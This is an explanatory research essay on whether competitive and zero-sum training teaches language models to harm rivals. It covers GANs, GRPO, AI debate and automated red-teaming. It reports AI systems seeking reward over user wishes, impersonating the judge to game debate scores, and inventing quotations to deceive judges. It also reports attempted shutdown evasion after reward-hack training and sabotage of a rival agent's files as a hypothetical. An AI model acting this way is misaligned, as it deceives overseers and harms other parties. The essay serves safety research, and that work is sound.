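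Networks often succeed by tracking something simpler than their designers intended. Højmark and colleagues recall an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin. Because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, the agent learned to run to the right. *Physics of RL* mentions an extreme case in which an agent could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment. The closest thing to a harm feature in a go program may be "fewer white stones", which has no equivalent on a company server.

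The result of the earlier calculation depends heavily on the harm feature. Without it, training splits the credit between "my score rises" and "I win", giving each a weight of 3, and the agent plays exactly as well as before. But it is now indifferent to free damage, and it chooses earning a point over doing damage 95% of the time.

The argument is much weaker for language models, which can represent other parties and what they want. Højmark and colleagues expect any capable model to have concepts of the user it talks to, the developer that trains it and the grader that scores it. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one of these parties, and then used invented documents to teach them what the parties liked. Some documents covered list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. The version trained to please the grader used them 81 percentage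 points more often when the documents said that the grader liked them and users didn't than when the documents said the reverse. On short programming tasks, all three versions followed the party they had learned to please, although on three other sets of tasks the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader.

So a language model can learn from one source what somebody wants and act on it in a different setting. A model that can do this to please someone could presumably also do it to thwart someone.

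Even if a language model has a concept of disappointment, it may not use it to play noughts and crosses, and reward strengthens only what contributed to the winning moves. Representing what the other player wants is more useful in bargaining and bluffing games. If zero-sum training does create a drive to harm opponents, those games seem a more likely source than board games.

### Habits that depend on the setting

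A model that has learned to make opponents lose may do so only in contexts that resemble its training. The clearest evidence comes from *inoculation prompting*, a technique for keeping a language model from picking up an unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the training examples. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in capitals, but in English. They suggest that the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, which reduced the pressure to change the model's behavior everywhere. The model may have learned to use Spanish only when something in the context calls for it.

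In that experiment the instruction described the trait, but 2026 work by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that even a fixed, arbitrary prompt can have a similar effect. If the same prompt accompanies the training examples, the model may show what it learned only when that prompt is present. The Center calls this *conditionalization* and investigated it in seven inoculation setups. It can affect good traits as well as bad ones, so a model may lose behavior that the developer wanted to keep.

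Competitive training uses a lot of fixed wording. Each game may open with the same statement of the rules, name the model "Player 1" and display a running score. If conditionalization works the same way there, the model could learn to attack opponents when those words appear and to behave as it did before elsewhere. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect with much worse behavior in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models to write insecure code whenever a certain trigger appeared. The models then gave malicious and deceptive answers on unrelated topics, but only when the trigger was present.

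This is hard to rely on because a cue can be broad. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found that when one inoculation prompt is used throughout training, prompts that resemble it still bring out the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues also saw misaligned answers, though very rarely, with no special prompt.

Variety in training probably broadens the cue further. When Brown and Young trained maze agents on goals with a greater number of different features, the agents later pursued more kinds of objects. A model that has played hundreds of differently worded games can't rely on any one phrase as its cue. But the games all still involve another party, some measure of success and a result that depends on comparing the two sides. Auctions and lawsuits also fit that description. Two AI agents bidding for the same contract would meet nearly every condition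 under which attacking was rewarded in training.

The Center found that rephrasing the training prompts reduced conditionalization and restored the desired trait in ordinary use, but also strengthened the undesired trait there. A developer who varies the wording of games so that reasoning skills carry over to other work may also help hostile habits carry over.

It is unclear how far this applies to self-play. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and they leave open whether inoculation works in reinforcement learning. In the game-playing agents described earlier, balance carried over well but shelter-building did not, so neither outcome would be surprising.

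### Motives that pay in every environment

Developers rarely train a language model on zero-sum games alone. Suppose a developer uses 100 environments, of which 10 are two-player games and 90 are coding and mathematics problems with no opponent. Making somebody lose earns reward only in the 10 games, while working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in all 100. Suppose also that practice in one environment has a tenth of its effect in each of the others. A harm motive then grows 1.9 times as fast as with a single game, and reward-seeking grows 10.9 times as fast as with a single environment. Both figures would be 10.9 if all 100 environments were games, so the harm motive grows more slowly here because most of the environments have no opponent.

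The comparison gives reward-seeking somewhat too much credit. In the *Physics of RL* model, reward-seeking can win out in a single environment if it earns more reward from the start, or if the agent improves at it faster than at the alternatives. When an agent is choosing a chess move, thinking about the grader may neither earn more reward nor lead to faster improvement.

Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety research group Redwood Research have tried to make this sort of reasoning precise with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures. They checked it across training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

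The best evidence that this happens in a real training run is the study of OpenAI's o3, in which a late version of the model kept or broke a promise according to what it believed the grader rewarded. The design matters here, because reward-seeking is easy to confuse with ordinary helpfulness. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions and starts to use them, it may simply assume that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials, so they set the grader against another party. One copy of the model read documents in which the grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops, and a second copy read the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

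grader gap = (how often the first copy uses comprehensions) − (how often the second copy does).

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both the grader and users, positive for one that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows users.

They repeated this with three points of coding style that have no right answer. Besides the grader and users, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, taken from early to late in the run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, whichever party the grader was compared with. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. So the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to any authority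 they read about. The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on the test with the promise, but weaker and less consistent on two other sets.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the measure to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. After this training, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes one case in which o3 returned 4 when the user had asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

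Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not replicate the effect. One negative result on another model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but a developer can't assume that varied training will produce a reward-seeker, and has even less reason to assume that reward-seeking will displace everything else. None of these experiments included a rival that the model could harm.

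Reward-seeking is also less reassuring than it may sound, because a reward-seeker will still harm a rival wherever it believes a grader rewards the harm. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader too, so the harm could continue after training ends. If agent A on the company server believes nobody is scoring anything, its behavior is hard to predict, because it no longer sees a reward to seek.

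Varied training may also favor related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if reward-seekers are plausible, so is a wider family of similar motives, with different risks. For example, a model might want its developer to keep it and discard its competitors, which could give it a reason to undermine a rival even in an ungraded task.

The solitary tasks in the mixture, such as mathematics problems, also don't directly weaken a motive to harm, because they neither reward nor penalize harm. They can only help other motives grow faster. To weaken a harm motive directly, a developer needs tasks in which hurting someone lowers the reward, like the choices between damage and a point in the previous section.

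### Knowing that a game is only a game

People who bluff at poker don't usually go on to lie outside the game, and athletes often judge conduct in a match by standards they wouldn't apply elsewhere. Language models are trained on many descriptions of this division, in rule books, match reports and novels, so a model starts competitive training with an explanation of why attacking an opponent is allowed. If it interprets the opponent as a willing player in a contest with limits, training may strengthen its tendency to play hard in games without changing how it treats anyone else.

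What a model learns from an action can depend heavily on the reason for it. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, the models became malicious on many unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The rules of a game might likewise be a harmless reason for taking an opponent's pieces.

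Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that during reinforcement learning a model tries out reasons as well as actions, including ways of seeing itself, and that the reward constrains the reasons much less than the actions. If training reinforces reasons and actions together, winning will strengthen whichever attitude the model had while playing, whether it regarded the match as a friendly contest or itself as ruthless. Both attitudes earn the same reward, so a developer could encourage the friendlier one without making the model win less often.

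But training can weaken this prior knowledge, and a habit learned in a harmless setting may not stay harmless. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Afterwards, GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Its prior knowledge presumably included the fact that a poem is a small matter, but its misbehavior still spread beyond such tasks. However, these models were trained to imitate cheating, whereas capturing a queen in chess is within the rules. Taylor and colleagues also want to see the result confirmed with more realistic tasks and training methods.

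Nobody can yet reliably predict how far a trait will spread. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a test in which a research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, measured the effects on all 24, and invited others to predict the results. The winning outside entry had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, or 0.28 if its blank answers count as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was 0.85. Predictions this weak give little support to confident claims that competitive play will stay inside the game or that it will spread beyond it.

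### If the arguments are wrong

Different results in the company server case would count against each of the four arguments. If self-play on bare board positions, with no words and no described opponent, made a language model more willing to corrupt B's files, then harm would not depend on thinking about anyone's interests during the game. The argument from missing concepts would then be wrong even in the case where it seems strongest.

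If habits don't depend on their setting, A should damage the files about as often when the scene describes a quiet maintenance job as when it includes a scoreboard and a rival's entry on the screen. If sabotage instead rose steadily as the scene came to look more like the training games, that would mean the habit does depend on its setting, but that a wide range of game-like scenes can trigger it.

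The argument from mixed training fails if adding solitary tasks, while keeping the number of games the same, does not change the rate of sabotage. It also fails if A's beliefs about graders do not affect that rate. If an agent learns from documents like those in the o3 study that graders penalize vandalism, and still corrupts the files, it has some motive other than reward.

If knowing about games offers no protection, describing the training matches as friendly contests should produce no less sabotage than describing them as real conflicts. If the knowledge protects at first but training erodes that protection, the friendly description should produce less sabotage after a short run but make little difference after a long one, with sabotage rising under both descriptions. A developer who tested only early versions of the model would miss this change.

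## Zero-sum objectives with no one to harm

Several widely used training methods are mathematically zero-sum, although the system has no opponent it could hurt. Their names and derivations use terms like "adversary" and "game", but these terms describe the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Three questions help determine whether such a method could teach a policy to harm anyone.

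- Does the policy have an action that lowers another party's payoff?
- Does it represent that party as having interests?
- Does the developer go on to deploy the same policy?

Payoff here means what a party receives, before any comparison with what others receive. Otherwise, a sprinter would count as harming the other runners by running fast. If a policy has no action that lowers another party's payoff, training can't reinforce harm, because none occurs. If it has such an action but doesn't represent the loss as mattering to anyone, it can learn at most a strategy that applies only within the game. A motive to harm does little damage if the developer deletes the network that has it. Coding agents A and B, on their shared server, can lower another party's payoff and represent the loss as mattering to someone, and the developer doesn't delete their networks.

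### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce realistic images or other data. The generator turns random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator looks at an image and gives the probability D that it is real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares them to a counterfeiter and the police. If x is a real image and E stands for an average, the discriminator's cost is

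J_D = −½ E[log D(x)] − ½ E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

which is low when D is close to 1 for real images and close to 0 for fakes. In the simplest version the generator's cost is J_G = −J_D, so the game is exactly zero-sum.

That version trains badly. Early on, the discriminator spots the fakes easily, and the generator then gets almost no signal about how to improve. The usual remedy is a different generator cost,

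J_G = −½ E[log D(G(z))].

If the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, this cost pushes the discriminator's raw score for that fake upwards 99 times as strongly as the zero-sum cost does. But the generator's and discriminator's costs no longer cancel. They add up to 1.04 when the discriminator gives every image 50%, and to 2.31 when it gives real images 99% and fakes 1%. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) points out that even the original GAN code used this cost for its published experiments. So GANs, the best-known example of zero-sum training in machine learning, usually aren't trained with zero-sum costs. The change matters less than one might expect, because both versions have the same stationary points, where training has nothing left to adjust, as *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) notes.

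The generator can raise the discriminator's loss, so it can hurt the other player, at least numerically. But its only input is random numbers, so it never observes the discriminator and has no need to model the discriminator's objective. After training, the developer uses the generator to make images without the discriminator.

Even during training, the generator and discriminator need not be described as hostile to each other. The discriminator in effect estimates how much more common an image is among real data than among the generator's output, and training passes this information to the generator. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* therefore suggests that one could also think of the discriminator as a teacher, which leaves the equations unchanged.

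### An attacker that is only a calculation

Image classifiers can fail when someone changes a picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers to withstand such changes by solving

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The change δ must come from a set S of small changes. The inner part searches for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the network to make that change harmless.

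The "adversary" in this game is a procedure called projected gradient descent. It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, and pulls back any that pass the limit. After several rounds, the network trains on the altered picture with the correct label. The procedure has no parameters of its own, so it learns nothing from one picture to the next. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits was still right more than 89% of the time against the strongest attacks they tried, and their network for small color photographs was right 46% of the time.

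The classifier can only name what is in a picture. A correct answer lowers the number that the attacking procedure is designed to raise, but that number isn't a payoff to anyone, so the classifier has no one's interests to represent. The classifier that the developer deploys has had no practice at harming anybody. The attacking procedure is designed to cause failure, like the adversary that lay on the floor to make a runner fall. But that adversary was a trained policy that someone could have used elsewhere, while this procedure leaves no policy to keep.

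Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the zero-sum version produces weak attacks. A label is either right or wrong, so the error gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. Developers therefore use a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error. Lowering this loss helps the defender because it pushes the error down too, but an attacker can raise the loss without making the label wrong.

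Suppose an attacker can alter a picture in two ways to fool a classifier that chooses among ten labels. The first leaves the correct label with a probability of 11% and the other nine with about 9.9% each. The second leaves the correct label with 49% and one wrong label with 51%. The classifier's loss is 2.2 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so an attacker that maximizes the loss picks the first, even though only the second fools the classifier. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the gap between the best wrong label's score and the correct label's score. The attacker and classifier then have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the attack matches or beats the strongest existing ones. Whether an objective is zero-sum is evidently a poor guide to how much damage the attacker does.

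The attacker and defender can also both be language models that interact during training, as in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026). In that case, the answers to the three questions are less reassuring.

### Answers that compete for approval

Language models learn much of how they respond from human preferences. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict those comparisons. The language model then learns to produce answers that score higher.

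Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without the single score. They write P(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′ when the prompt is x, and they look for the policy

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

which does as well as possible against whichever rival policy is hardest to beat. If one policy's payoff is P, the other's is 1 − P, so the game is constant-sum.

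Researchers set up a game to serve people who disagree about which answer is better. Suppose two thirds of people prefer answer B to A, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer C to B. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Munos and colleagues work through an example of this kind in which a tiny shift in the population makes a score-maximizing policy give the same answer every time. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time, which they consider fairer to a divided public.

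The rival is usually a version of the policy itself. Munos and colleagues use either a blend of the current and initial policies or a moving average of past versions. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy is enough because the game is the same for both players. Their method, SPO, has the policy make several attempts and rewards each by how often a judge prefers it to the others. They tested it on simulated control tasks and left language models to later work.

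*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for language models, called SPPO. If an answer wins a share w of its comparisons with the current policy's other answers, training aims to multiply the answer's probability by e raised to the power η(w − ½), where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time becomes about 1.35 times as likely, one that wins 20% of the time becomes 0.74 times as likely, and one that wins half the time stays as likely as before. The paper also shows that the win rate plays exactly the same role as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. SPPO can therefore be described without mentioning a game, as training a policy to write answers people like.

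Researchers are still extending the approach. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) uses more than two players. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of game to diffusion models, which generate images. *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts SPPO's preference margins according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

A language model can represent other parties' interests, and developers do deploy the models they train this way. But during this training, the policy has no action that could harm its opponent. It can't see or change the rival answer, so it can win only by writing something the judge prefers. It might do that by flattering or misleading the judge, which is a danger when a developer trains a model on whatever an audience likes best. That would harm the audience, but it wouldn't make the rival answer any worse.

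### Scores relative to a group

 
*APR* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, calls group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the "currently mainstream method". *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to save computing. Earlier methods trained a second large network to predict how much reward to expect, so that training could reinforce answers that did better than expected. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward as the expectation. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

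Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a mathematics problem, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Attempt | Reward if only attempt 1 is correct | Advantage | Reward if attempts 1 and 2 are correct | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
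| **1** | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| **2** | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| **3** | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

The advantages add up to zero in both cases. Attempt 1 is correct in both, but its advantage falls from 1.73 to 1 when attempt 2 also succeeds. This looks like the kind of reward where one competitor benefits when another fails.

The resemblance is exact when the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) shows that the advantage is then a fixed multiple of the difference between an attempt's own reward and the average reward of the others. This difference is the relative payoff from the section on rankings, which puts a spite weight of 1/(n − 1) on each rival, or one third in a group of four.

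But attempt 1 can't make attempt 2 worse, so the other attempts' rewards only determine a number that training subtracts from attempt 1's reward. That number is the same whatever answer attempt 1 gives, so subtracting it doesn't favor any answer. On average, the update points in the same direction as it would if training used attempt 1's reward alone.

Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the model learns. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that in groups of two the better attempt always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the difference. The resulting reward term is the same as in Nash learning, up to constants. Suppose one kind of answer always scores 0.6, while another scores 1 four times in ten and 0.5 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.7, but the first scores higher in 60% of comparisons, so training in pairs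 favors it. As in go, rewarding wins can teach different behavior than rewarding points, but neither lets one attempt interfere with another.

This depends on keeping the attempts separate. If four coding attempts could access each other's files, the weight of one third would become a real incentive to lower the others' scores.

### Could relative scoring still teach rank-seeking?

A language model may know how its developer trains it. While working on a problem, it might reason that its answer has to beat the other attempts, and try harder as a result. If the answer is correct, training strengthens that reasoning, and the model could end up wanting to be ahead of others even though it never had a way to harm them.

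A model could learn to think competitively this way, but plain subtraction of the group average doesn't make that more likely. A competitive thought is rewarded because it led to a correct answer, and the same thought would get the same average update under an absolute reward. The model's input also doesn't include the other attempts or their scores, so it can't detect whether it is ahead while it writes.

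The objection is stronger against methods that reward rank directly. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, where no checker can determine which answer is correct. A judge that scores each plan separately tends to give good plans nearly the same score, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9, and its random errors are about as large as the real differences. Dividing by the scores' small standard deviation then magnifies the errors. *ArenaRL* therefore has the judge compare plans in pairs and ranks them in a knockout tournament. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) tests a related baseline that rewards each answer by its share of wins against the others, and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scores answers by comparing them with the rest of their group.

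Both "come out ahead of the others" and "write the plan this judge will like best" fully describe success under such a reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two motives. Having the judge read two plans together also creates a small opportunity for sabotage. A plan could warn that cheaper itineraries are usually unreliable, and if that lowered the judge's opinion of the other plan, training would reinforce the warning. Judging each plan separately would remove this opportunity but bring back the noisy scores.

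The evidence on rank-seeking is indirect. *ArenaRL* measures the quality of travel plans, research reports and writing, and SPPO's tests also measure answer quality, so neither shows how a model would treat a rival. The language models that chose competitively in *neuralFOMO*'s point-allocation games could have learned to do so from human writing. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 shows that reinforcement learning can change what a model responds to, but seeking a grader's approval is different from trying to get ahead of others.

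A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same checker, one using GRPO and the other using the older method, in which a separate network predicts the reward. Both would then answer the point-allocation questionnaire described in the first section. If the GRPO copy gave up points to widen its lead more often than the other copy, the argument from subtraction would be incomplete. A third copy, trained on tournament ranks, would show whether rewarding rank itself makes the difference.

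## Debate and automated red-teaming

AI safety researchers use zero-sum games too. In *debate*, two copies of a language model argue in front of a judge. In *automated red-teaming*, one model tries to make another misbehave so that training can correct the fault. Both can meet all three parts of the previous section's test, including the last, because the developer may deploy the same network that did the attacking.

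### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a five-step game, as a way for people to supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do.

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so each agent learns to maximize its own chance of winning.

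In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to check, rather than compare every destination.

For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge checks. If Alice's total was right, Bob can't win.

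The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium. They treat the claim as something to test in each setting. After training, the developer needs only the answer from step 2, so the deployed model can work without an opponent.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the judge as part of the rules that set the payoffs, not as a player. Misleading the judge therefore doesn't lower a debater's payoff unless the judge notices. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a safeguard from the original proposal, under which a judge who catches a debater lying should automatically vote against that debater.

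### Training models to debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could help the judge answer more accurately. Two copies of a small Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of each story that they quoted. Each copy defended an assigned answer, and one of the two answers was always wrong. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in that side.

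The debaters' win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained "consultants", which argue for an answer with no opponent. The consultants became more persuasive too, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

Google DeepMind has since tried debate on a much stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one Gemini model play both Alice and Bob on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice gets six votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

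In a comparison run without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, mainly by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Almost all her solutions did this by the time training was 60% complete, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With Bob present, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and then held steady. Training with an answer key instead of the judge reached 77.3%.

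### What the critic learns to attack

Bob can lower Alice's reward by pointing out a real mistake, by persuading the judge of a mistake that isn't there, or by making Alice look untrustworthy. Only the first helps someone who wants the right answer. The reward 1 − r depends on the votes, regardless of how Bob wins them.

The debaters in the short-story experiment seem to have had little effect on each other. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, where neither side could reply, worked just as well as longer ones. After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. They won mostly by making a better case for their own side, and their opponents lost as a result.

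Bob, by contrast, has no answer of his own to defend. He earns reward only when someone else fails, and in the earlier calculation that kind of reward created an especially strong motive to harm. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. This is because he gets nothing if he concedes and all eight votes go to Alice, while a quibble that wins over a single vote earns him 0.125.

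Kenton and colleagues found that Bob learned the same adversarial, nitpicking behavior under two different prompts. The default prompt called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against Alice. This suggests that describing a contest as friendly may not make competitive training harmless. The description didn't make the model less adversarial during the game, though it may still affect what the model does after training, which the experiment didn't examine.

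Bob's attacks depended on the judge. With the standard judge, he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question. Without a word limit on critiques, he won almost every debate by writing at great length, which the judge mistook for quality. Kenton and colleagues now think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

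The closest thing to hostility towards the opponent appeared when Alice could give a rebuttal. With the weakened judge, her rebuttals used capital letters and accused Bob. But the extra round also made the judge more reliable and Alice's solutions more accurate. Her accusations may have been just another way to win votes, since she addressed all of them to a judge who could reward them. A tester looking for a drive to harm would have to check whether Alice still attacked Bob when there were no votes to win.

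### Attackers and defenders

In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes requests designed to get an unsafe answer, a defender model responds, and a judge scores the response. Developers do this to find weaknesses before the public does.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero-sum version. The judge gives each response a score S from 1 (a safe refusal or redirection) to 5 (a complete safety failure). The attacker receives (S − 1)/4 and the defender receives (5 − S)/4, which add up to 1. A score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

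One network plays both roles with the same weights, so the model that learns to refuse also learns to attack. If the two rewards count equally, their total is always 1, so the network can learn only because training credits each role's text with that role's reward. Crediting the roles separately should favor behavior that depends on the role, though a motive such as "win, whichever side I'm on" would work in both.

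Paulus and colleagues, who developed a method called AdvGame, argue against both zero-sum rewards and shared weights. A zero-sum attacker is rewarded whenever the defender does badly, even when the defender produces gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

| Defender's response | Defender's reward | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
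|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe alternative** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Harmful answer** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Gibberish** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker is rewarded exactly when the defender fails, but the AdvGame attacker earns nothing for some of the defender's failures. The AdvGame attacker should therefore have less reason to value the other side's failure in general, although Paulus and colleagues chose the reward to get better attacks and didn't test for spite.

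AdvGame also gives the attacker and defender separate weights. Paulus and colleagues reason that a network that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to use as a defender. Results from Wang and colleagues, who used a shared network for both roles, give this some support. Training reduced the success rate of attacks on one of the models they defended from between 39% and 95% to at most 3%. But in the attacker's role, their trained system got harmful answers out of GPT-4o 59% of the time.

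*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third learner, an evaluator, and trains the attacker, defender and evaluator in turn. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful answer. The attacker gains reward for succeeding against several different models and for preserving the meaning of the original request, and loses reward for repeating itself. The evaluator learns from labels voted on by a panel of other models, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the attacker or the defender wins.

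| | Wang and colleagues | AdvGame | TriPlay-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rewards** | Zero-sum | Not zero-sum | Not zero-sum |
| **Weights** | Shared by attacker and defender | Separate | Separate for all three roles |
| **Model meant for use** | The shared network | The defender, with the attacker kept as a testing tool | The defender |
| **Side effects measured** | Mathematics, coding, knowledge, refusal of safe requests | Knowledge, instruction-following, chat quality, refusal of safe requests | Reasoning, coding, instruction-following |

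All three methods made the defender much safer, but their effect on its other abilities varied. One of Wang and colleagues' models fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on a standard test of general knowledge. Tan and colleagues' largest defender changed by no more than about one point on any of four benchmarks, while its failure rate on one set of attacks dropped from 31.5% to 4.6%.

AdvGame reduced the rate of successful attacks on a Qwen model from 31.6% to 4.7% on one benchmark, while an earlier zero-sum method with shared weights reduced it to 16.8%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of zero-sum rewards, because AdvGame also changed how the judge works and how training generates its examples. A version closer to the earlier method kept AdvGame's non-zero-sum rewards and separate weights but had the judge score each response individually, and it reduced the rate only to 14.9%.

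Of these measurements, refusals of safe requests come closest to measuring hostility. A policy trained only against opponents may come to treat everyone as an opponent, like the agent in the earlier example that turns down good deals. AdvGame's Llama defender complied with 69.9% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, down from 98.8% before training. On another test of harmless requests, its compliance rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%, so training did not make it refuse harmless requests more often in general. A model can also refuse out of caution without wanting the user to fail.

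### Models told to compete for survival

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a prompt alone makes a debate competitive. They put four leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) into a group discussion. In the ordinary version, the models just discussed a task. In the competitive version, the researchers used the prompt to tell the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". They also told the models that completing the task came first.

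Another model then rated each contribution for inflated claims about the writer's own work, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an over-competition score.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding facts** | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| **Research questions** | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
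| **Persuasive essays** | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

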